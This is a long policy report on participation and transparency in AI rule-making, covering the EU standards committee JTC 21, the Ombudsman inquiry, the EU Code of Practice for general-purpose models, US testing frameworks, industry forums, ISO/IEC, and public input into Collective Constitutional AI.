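An expert joins JTC 21 through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee's work for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company or charity pays a membership fee to the national body and can then ask to join the national delegation. A company with branches in several EU countries can do this in each of them, but a charity with one office can do it in only one country.

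The experts write the text, but only the national bodies vote on it. The European Commission has seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises the AI Act. These observers probably have a good deal of influence, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission accepts it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

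Following a standard does not guarantee a good result, so someone has to argue for specifying the result while the standard is still being drafted. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, points out that a standard might prescribe steps for detecting and reducing bias in data. A company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair when the investigation appeared, acknowledged that standards tend to specify a process more than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

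### The four Annex III organisations

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards committees. They are called Annex III organisations, after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that sets their criteria. All four follow JTC 21, but by the European Commission's account, some are much more active than others.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year |
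|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Leads the working group on operational aspects | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads a task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions | €366,000 |

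These grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all of the organisations' work on standards, not just AI. Almost 40% of the money goes to SBS. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation regulation, published in June 2025, found that EU funding offset most of the organisations' costs.

Annex III organisations can contribute to drafts, argue in meetings and lead groups. The Commission also consults them before it requests a standard. They cannot vote on the final text, so they have influence mainly during drafting, when the need for consensus gives their objections some weight.

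SBS has the most powerful position of the four. Its working group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (how a company shows that it meets the requirements). This may help small firms against large ones, but it doesn't include the people affected by AI. For example, a small firm that sells software for screening job applicants has to comply with the standards, and its interests may well conflict with the applicants'.

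The four categories also leave gaps. High-risk uses of AI include migration, policing and public benefits. An asylum seeker whose application an AI system flags as suspicious is not a consumer of that system, and a trade union has no particular mandate to represent someone who isn't allowed to work. Other civil society organisations that take part cover some of this ground, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. They are not among the organisations that Annex III entitles to regular funding, though the Commission has given temporary grants to bring in civil society experts.

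Like the self-help groups that nominate patients in Germany, these organisations represent other people. The published figures do not show whether any member of JTC 21 has personally lost a benefit or a job because of an AI system.

### Is industry in the majority?

Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn and other public sites to identify 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21, and sorted them by employer. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the four groups it reported.

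| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of participants, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO). The European Commission had no official figures, but its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

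A year later, the European Commission gave a different answer. It said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025.

Both counts could be accurate. If the 29 people in the last row were mostly public officials, staff of standards bodies and independent experts, then 65 of the 143 people (45%) came from outside industry, even by the campaign group's count. The rest of the difference could come from how each count treated consultants. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while a researcher reading their LinkedIn profile would put them under consultancies. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as independent would bring the total outside industry to 72, or just over half.

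The samples differ too. The committee received 146 responses from 195 eligible members and observers, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that nobody can fully guarantee that these are representative. If 74 of the 146 came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the other 49 were also from outside industry. Consumer advocates are probably more likely than company engineers to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness.

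A search of LinkedIn may err in the opposite direction, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role in writing standards. The campaign group also found fewer than three-quarters of JTC 21's registered experts, who numbered more than 200 according to the Commission in January 2025.

CEN and CENELEC's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. Adding a field for employer to the registration form would be an easy way to get an exact count of where the experts work.

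But even an exact count might not show much about the involvement of affected people. The Commission's "more than half" combines civil society with academics, officials and independents, who may have different priorities. An official from an economics ministry, for example, may care most about the country's software exports. The Commission gave no separate figure for civil society, so its reply does not contradict the campaign group's 9%.

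That 9% is higher than the share of patients in the average German guideline group and lower than the share of lay members on a typical NICE committee. JTC 21's 13 civil society experts also have to cover five working groups. That averages fewer than three experts per group unless some attend several, and each extra group means more meetings and drafts to read.

### How companies can lead without a majority

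Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on the committee, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. These 15 people from the largest technology companies make up only about a tenth of its list, roughly the same share as civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee.

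In an interview with the campaign group, Shrishak said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy, such as one on risk management, can submit it, and other members then spend their time proposing changes to that company's text. The closer the final standard is to the policy, the less the company has to change. This gives large companies an advantage even if they are a minority, because most charities have no risk management policy for AI to submit.

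Companies can also make their support look wider than it is. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to voice very similar opinions, and later turned out to have the same line manager. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. These are anecdotes from a campaign group's interviews, and nobody has counted how often such things happen. Shared employers are hard to notice, though, because the procedure gives members only a speaker's name and country.

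Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Some interviewees believed that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. A patient charity that concealed a drug company's funding would cause the same problem in a guideline group, because other members could not judge how much weight to give its views.

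Companies want different things, but Hallensleben said many participants prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. Global companies also want European standards to stay close to the international ones written by ISO and IEC.

The European Commission defends a central role for industry by arguing that companies have the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and that they are the main users of the finished standards. Both are reasonable grounds for including companies, since standards can't protect people unless engineers can apply them. But neither justifies letting companies' experts take part without disclosing who employs them.

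### Rules that require inclusion

Article 5 of the standardisation regulation (1025/2012) requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of all relevant interests, including consumers, workers and small firms. The bodies must report to the Commission each year on how they have done this.

For AI, the standards bodies also have to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of those concerned. Neither rule defines how many people from each interest would be appropriate. NICE's minimum of two lay members is modest, but anyone can check whether a committee meets it. A standards body's report can describe invitations and newsletters without showing that anyone's influence has grown.

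JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness goes further than these rules require. ETUC and SBS proposed the group, and an ETUC representative has led it since it started work in January 2023, recently with a co-chair from ANEC. Its monthly meetings include civil society organisations, Commission officials and a few people from industry. It produces a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers and ran the 2025 survey. It has proposed measures to make the process more inclusive, but according to the Commission's reply, these are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which is closed to the public.

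The Commission's evaluation found that Annex III organisations had become more active as their funding grew, but were still held back because standards take years to write, participation is expensive, and many organisations lack people with the right skills. The organisations also felt that scattered participation in national bodies weakened them at the European level. Hallensleben told the campaign group that large companies usually have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits commit everything they can.

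These problems would remain even if CEN and CENELEC published every document. But publishing the documents would be much easier than fixing the problems, and the campaign group took its demand for publication to the European Ombudsman.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The group complained on 16 July 2025 that the Commission had not ensured a transparent, inclusive and accountable process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also called for public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests.

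Its legal argument relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the work of standards bodies to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The campaign group concluded that these standards should also be written according to the principles of openness that apply to law-making.

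The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what standards bodies produce and how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

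The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the finished standards, but it read *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly. It said that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes, which have no legal effect. It added that releasing such documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

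This makes some sense, because a draft binds nobody and the committee may still abandon it. But people get a right to read the text only when it is too late to change it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by opening the draft to comment, but it does not show who wrote the draft or which alternatives they rejected.

The Commission also said that the department responsible does not receive the minutes directly and holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Officials may still be able to read the minutes. Five people in the AI Office have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform, and the Commission had told the campaign group in 2025 that the minutes are uploaded there after each meeting.

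The confidentiality rules may be narrower than many members think. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. In the fuller version in the European Commission's reply, this ban applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and the person concerned can consent to being identified. Yet one non-profit participant believed the rules forbade even discussing who was on the committee. Under a separate rule, working documents should stay within the participating organisations.

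### Would conflict-of-interest rules exclude industry?

The campaign group wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission called these rules unsuitable for standards. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge.

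This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but most of the complaint was about disclosure. An IBM engineer could declare her employer and carry on working. NICE already handles many declared interests this way.

On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards. In 2025, the Commission had also cited data protection as a reason for keeping the list of members closed. That may justify withholding names and contact details, but CEN and CENELEC could still publish the number of experts from each employer.

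### What the Ombudsman decided

Anjinho was not fully satisfied with the reply and wrote again in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained. The Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She wanted her staff to meet Commission officials before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency.

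The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

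The Commission can say that the Ombudsman cleared it, while the campaign group can cite her agreement with its main concern. Her decision does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because she investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It also does not oblige anyone to publish a list of members. The Commission would have to act on her suggestions, and the standards bodies would then have to cooperate.

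### Late standards and short deadlines

While the inquiry was under way, JTC 21 was behind schedule. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had already reported in 2024 that members often struggled to agree on what the new standards should cover. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the delay concerned it and that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. By February 2026, ETUC's newsletter reported that work had "accelerated significantly" since December. The main drafts had reached these stages:

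| Draft standard | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Failed to win enough votes in the public enquiry |
| Risk management | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| Bias | Under revision, due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
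| Data quality and governance | Under revision, due to go to the Commission by 15 June |

Faster work can make it harder for small organisations to participate. The editor of the draft on human oversight circulated a revised version in December. Members had until 4 January to ask the group to reconsider a change, and the group met to discuss these requests on 7 and 9 January. A three-day workshop on the drafts about bias and data also took place in Delft in early January. Requests on accuracy and robustness were due by 27 January, with meetings on 28 and 30 January.

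A company with four experts can divide this work between them, while a consumer organisation with one expert has to skip a draft, even after reading through the Christmas holidays. The faster pace probably led some civil society experts to drop out during these months, but there are no attendance figures to confirm this.

The quality management draft shows that a public enquiry can have consequences. National bodies vote as well as comment at this stage, and too few countries voted for the draft, representing too small a share of the population. The draft's editor prepared a response to each of the enquiry's 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider those responses.

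If that meeting had gone through every comment in eight-hour days, it would have had less than two minutes for each. In practice, the editor's response will often be final unless an expert has time to contest it. The vote doesn't show why countries objected. Some may have thought the draft protected people too little, and others that it required too much of companies.

More seats for civil society might not be enough. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, examined the draft AI Act and drew on interviews with experts about civil society's part in standards. It concludes that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret the Act's protections for fundamental rights. Its proposals include having the Commission write "common specifications" (detailed requirements that can replace a harmonised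 standard) and setting up a benchmarking institute.

Common specifications would move decisions about acceptable risk from private committees to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. They would not automatically give affected people a say, since Commission officials can also write rules without them. The Commission might also struggle to find enough technical expertise, although after reviewing the drafts in 2025 it was convinced that it had enough to assess standards. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

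## Who writes the safety rules for the most capable AI models?

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They don't cover the general-purpose models that such software often runs on, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The rules for these models come from a European code of practice, American guidance and testing arrangements, and documents that their developers write. The international bodies ISO and IEC also write formal standards, but those are for AI of every kind.

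| Text | Who drafts | Who may comment | Who decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | About 1,000 registered participants | The experts, then the Commission and member states | Every draft and the final text |
| NIST guidance | Agency staff | Anyone | NIST | Drafts and final texts |
| US testing framework | Federal officials with AI developers | At least three companies | Federal officials | Only the order behind it |
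| Frontier Model Forum reports | Staff and member companies | Those the Forum invites | The Forum | The reports it releases |
| ISO/IEC standards | Experts, mostly sent by national bodies | National bodies and approved liaison organisations | National bodies, by vote | Finished standards, usually for a fee |

### Europe's Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models have specific duties. If a model is so capable or widely used that it carries "systemic risks", its provider must assess and reduce them. The Code of Practice describes how to do this. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair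 the groups and write the text. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

This group was much larger than JTC 21, and its members didn't need a national standards body to appoint them. But participants only commented on what the experts wrote, so for most of them the process was a consultation.

Model providers also had private workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says these were held because the Code is mainly addressed to providers. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to all participants.

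Those minutes never arrived, according to people interviewed for *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl. The companies reportedly invited to the workshops included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand on an online platform and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion was published.

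Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the numbers, since providers made up only about one in 12 of the organisations. But a company that meets the drafters privately in every round depends less on numbers for its influence.

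Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, but they got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 recalls hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. Patients who first see a guideline as a finished draft are in much the same position. As the work drew to a close, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

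The AI Office included civil society even though the AI Act did not require it to. Unlike JTC 21, it also published every draft, so outsiders could see what changed between versions.

It is harder to see what happened to the comments. The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting as a consortium. Insiders told the campaign groups that consortium staff collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Hundreds of organisations wrote in, so the experts may have had time to read only a summary. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a company that works with several model providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were complaining to the European Ombudsman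 about conflicts of interest, six weeks before the separate complaint about JTC 21.

A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted a summary, but publishing the comments beside the summaries would have let anyone check whether they had.

### Which risks must a company look for?

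The sharpest dispute was over the list of risks. In the second draft, the experts separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then asked governments, in identical wording, to support moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional group. The experts moved it in the third draft, so providers would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The matching wording suggests the companies coordinated, but it doesn't prove they changed the experts' minds.

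A code's list of risks serves the same purpose as a guideline panel's list of outcomes. If the list leaves out discrimination, a company has no duty to test for it. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories objected that fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent had become optional. They also pointed out that outside evaluators would be limited to the risks a company had chosen to identify.

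The letter's signatories responded to three arguments for the change. One was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a code that resembled them would be easy to follow. The signatories replied that only one of these frameworks made a serious attempt to deal with human rights or child abuse material.

Another argument was that such harms depend on how somebody uses a model. That is reasonable for discrimination in hiring, because the same model can write a poem or rank applicants, and the employer chooses which. But it is a poor argument when applied to sexual images of children, which a model can produce directly unless its developer prevents it.

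The last issue was legal. Supporters of the change read the AI Act as limiting systemic risks to those that arise from a model's high-impact capabilities. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act rejected this reading. In a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law and called this "undemocratic". Whoever was right about the law, 13 experts were in practice deciding which harms the most powerful AI companies would have to investigate.

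The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider fundamental rights when it looks for other systemic risks, but the company itself first judges whether it has found one. The critics therefore got part of what they wanted, since companies must again consider discrimination, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

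Industry groups mostly found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the experts had deferred to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

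Because signing the Code is voluntary, the largest companies had influence that other participants could not gain from a seat in the process. An unnamed civil society representative told the campaign groups that the Code would be "a joke" if those companies did not sign. Doctors can also ignore a clinical guideline, but a guideline panel does not need to persuade a few particular doctors for its work to matter. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so by mid-2027 critics should have another chance to seek changes to the list.

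### NIST's open drafts and closed tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance for companies. It usually publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone and revises the text itself. It developed its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, this way.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also asks for comments before drafting. In January 2026, it requested information on how to secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. NIST started a broader initiative on standards for agents the following month.

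A trade union can answer a NIST request for comments as easily as Google can, without paying a membership fee. But NIST's questions about AI agents were mostly technical, such as how attackers hijack them. A call-centre worker whose employer is replacing colleagues with agents could have answered few of them. NIST also decides alone what to do with the comments and, unlike NICE, has no general duty to reply to each organisation that sends them.

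Testing is much less open. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, CAISI examines new models before release under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with these two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public can therefore comment on NIST's advice about testing without learning how a particular model performed.

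### A rulebook for invited companies

The most important American rules are now in a document that the public cannot read. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day government review, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, but he cancelled its signing in May, saying it might weaken America's lead.

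The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it. Officials must also design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" under which companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order has no step for public comment and gives NIST only a consulting role.

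Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the White House's AI framework before officials' 60-day deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers expected it to be made public. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

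The next day, officials went over the framework with a group of companies. Researchers, allied governments and uninvited firms learned nothing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a person familiar with the briefing said that two key terms, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", lacked a clear definition. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

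The rule-writing process excludes much of the industry as well as the public. Its critics include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would give the job to a civilian agency.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. This helps explain why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes of a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That may go too far, since nobody outside has seen the terms. Still,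 companies that have seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models will think hard before declining a voluntary review.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). That month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

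The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House had agreed in September to produce key documents. But on 30 October, it refused to release the rest. It listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

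The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The third is an odd fit if the text is the finished framework, as its date suggests, because officials had already discussed the framework with companies. A claim of classification is stronger in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with an order that classified the test and not the framework.

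The same administration had let the public comment on general AI policy, but not on the terms for reviewing a particular model. When it asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received more than 8,700 comments, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The non-profit publishes reports on how to assess and manage the risks of the most capable models. Its members are companies that build or deploy such models. A consumer group can contribute if the Forum asks it to, but cannot join and vote.

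Competitors do need somewhere to share information about dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to follow the Forum's advice. Problems arise when officials or independent experts treat company practice as the natural starting point for public rules. The chairs of the European Code did this when they defended the narrower list of risks partly on the grounds that it suited a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". Companies had written those frameworks for their own purposes, mostly with severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks in mind, and their decision to leave out discrimination became an argument for leaving it out of the Code.

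### Liaison status at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have a joint AI committee called SC 42. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission considered unsuitable for the AI Act. As in JTC 21, national standards bodies appoint most of the experts and cast the votes.

An international charity without a place in a national delegation can apply to become a liaison organisation. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) describes how this works across ISO and IEC. The charity must apply to each committee separately, and that committee's national members vote on the application. No rule sets a deadline for the vote, so the charity may miss the stage at which comments matter most. If it is admitted, it can comment on drafts but not vote.

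In Europe, the four Annex III organisations have the right to join any committee. At ISO and IEC, some committees have rejected applications from three of the four (ECOS, ETUC and SBS). ECOS led the work on the report and has an interest in easier access, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also supported the work. By ISO's own count, consumer representatives make up less than 1% of the people recorded in its technical bodies. That figure covers everything from ladders to software, so the share in SC 42 could be higher or lower.

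International rules also affect who has a say in European standards. About 40% of the harmonised standards that EU law cites are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts. When European and international bodies develop a standard in parallel, an Annex III organisation can comment during the European enquiry but cannot attend the international meeting that deals with its comments. This is less of a problem for AI than for, say, electrical equipment, because JTC 21 has written more of its own material to account for the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights.

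### Speed, secrecy and scarce skill

There are serious arguments for leaving the safety rules to a small group of experts. Models change within months, while standards take years to write. A public description of a dangerous capability might help someone use it. Few people know how to test whether a model can break into a computer network, and many of those who do work for AI companies.

Speed is the weakest of these reasons to exclude people. The experts who drafted the European Code took comments from about 1,000 participants and finished in just over nine months, ten weeks after the legal deadline. JTC 21 has a fraction of the participants and has been working since 2021, so the number of people commenting is not the main cause of delay. American officials had only 60 days, but NICE allows as little as two weeks for comments on a small update. The officials could have published a summary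 for two weeks of comment and met their deadline, though they would have had to read the replies quickly.

In a real emergency, such as when a released model turns out to help attackers, officials may have to act within hours. They can still hold a public discussion beforehand and agree on what would justify a shutdown. An agreed threshold matters more when officials must decide quickly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the action against Anthropic because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

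The case for secrecy is stronger, but it doesn't justify withholding everything the US government has withheld. Suppose the NSA gives a model 100 hacking tasks and treats it as covered by the rules if it completes at least 60. Publishing the tasks would let a company train its model to look safe, and might give attackers ideas. Publishing the threshold could tempt a company to aim for 59. But someone also has to choose 60 over, say, 40. A threshold of 40 would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones, including some that hospitals could use to find flaws in their own software.

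That choice depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a month's delay. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need help with cyber defence. Their managers know what a week without computers does to patients or customers, and they can explain it without seeing any of the test tasks. They would need a fair description of what a score means, such as "can break into a typical small hospital's network without expert help". Officials could probably write such a description without revealing much about the tasks.

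Value judgements are not always easy to separate from technical details. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* recommends treating any threshold, published or classified, as a first screen and combining it with tests of dangerous capabilities, incident reports and checks for changes after training. A small technical adjustment to one of these parts could change how much risk the public bears, and people who saw only the general policy would miss it. This is a reason to have someone independent present when officials make the adjustments, under the same kind of confidentiality agreement that NICE's lay members sign.

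None of this explains why the rest of the framework is secret. The list of trusted partners determines who can fix their systems first, so a water company that is not on it would want to know how to apply. Officials could publish the criteria for every entry except those that would point attackers to a weak target.

Specialists' scarce skills are a good reason to let them design the tests and interpret the results, but don't give them special authority over how much harm is acceptable or who should bear it. For example, a specialist might establish that a new safeguard cuts successful attacks from ten to two per 1,000 attempts but blocks 5% of legitimate requests from security researchers. More training in machine learning would not help the specialist decide whether that is a good trade.

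The specialists can fairly reply that people who don't understand the tests may fear the wrong things or misjudge the risks they accept. The remedy is to give them the missing facts, as the American College of Rheumatology's evidence tables should have done for its patient panel.

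## What has asking the public about AI rules achieved?

NIST's comment periods and the working groups on Europe's Code of Practice relied on people who already knew about them. Anthropic and OpenAI instead each recruited about 1,000 members of the public to propose or judge rules for chatbots, and universities and a patient organisation have recruited smaller groups to discuss AI policy.

### A constitution written by vote

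Anthropic developed a training method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the list. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to contribute.

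Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements:

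1. The researchers added 21 example statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things".
2. Each participant voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements, and could then propose new ones for others to vote on.
3. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were abusive, irrelevant or impossible to understand.
4. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns.
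5. The researchers selected the statements with the broadest support across the groups.

Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Of the statements, 275 passed moderation. The software found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

The researchers measured support across groups by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed. In this invented example, group A has 400 members and group B has 200.

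| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should never joke about religion | 98% | 65% | 87% | 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64 |
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The statement about religion would win a simple vote, but it ranks second by score because a third of group B does not support it. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, so the statement about religion would not have made the list, but the other one would.

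*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that principles chosen by a majority would also govern those who disagreed. The scoring reduces this problem, since a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group to pass. But it protects only minorities large enough to form their own group. If 30 blind participants had all rejected a principle, its score would hardly have changed.

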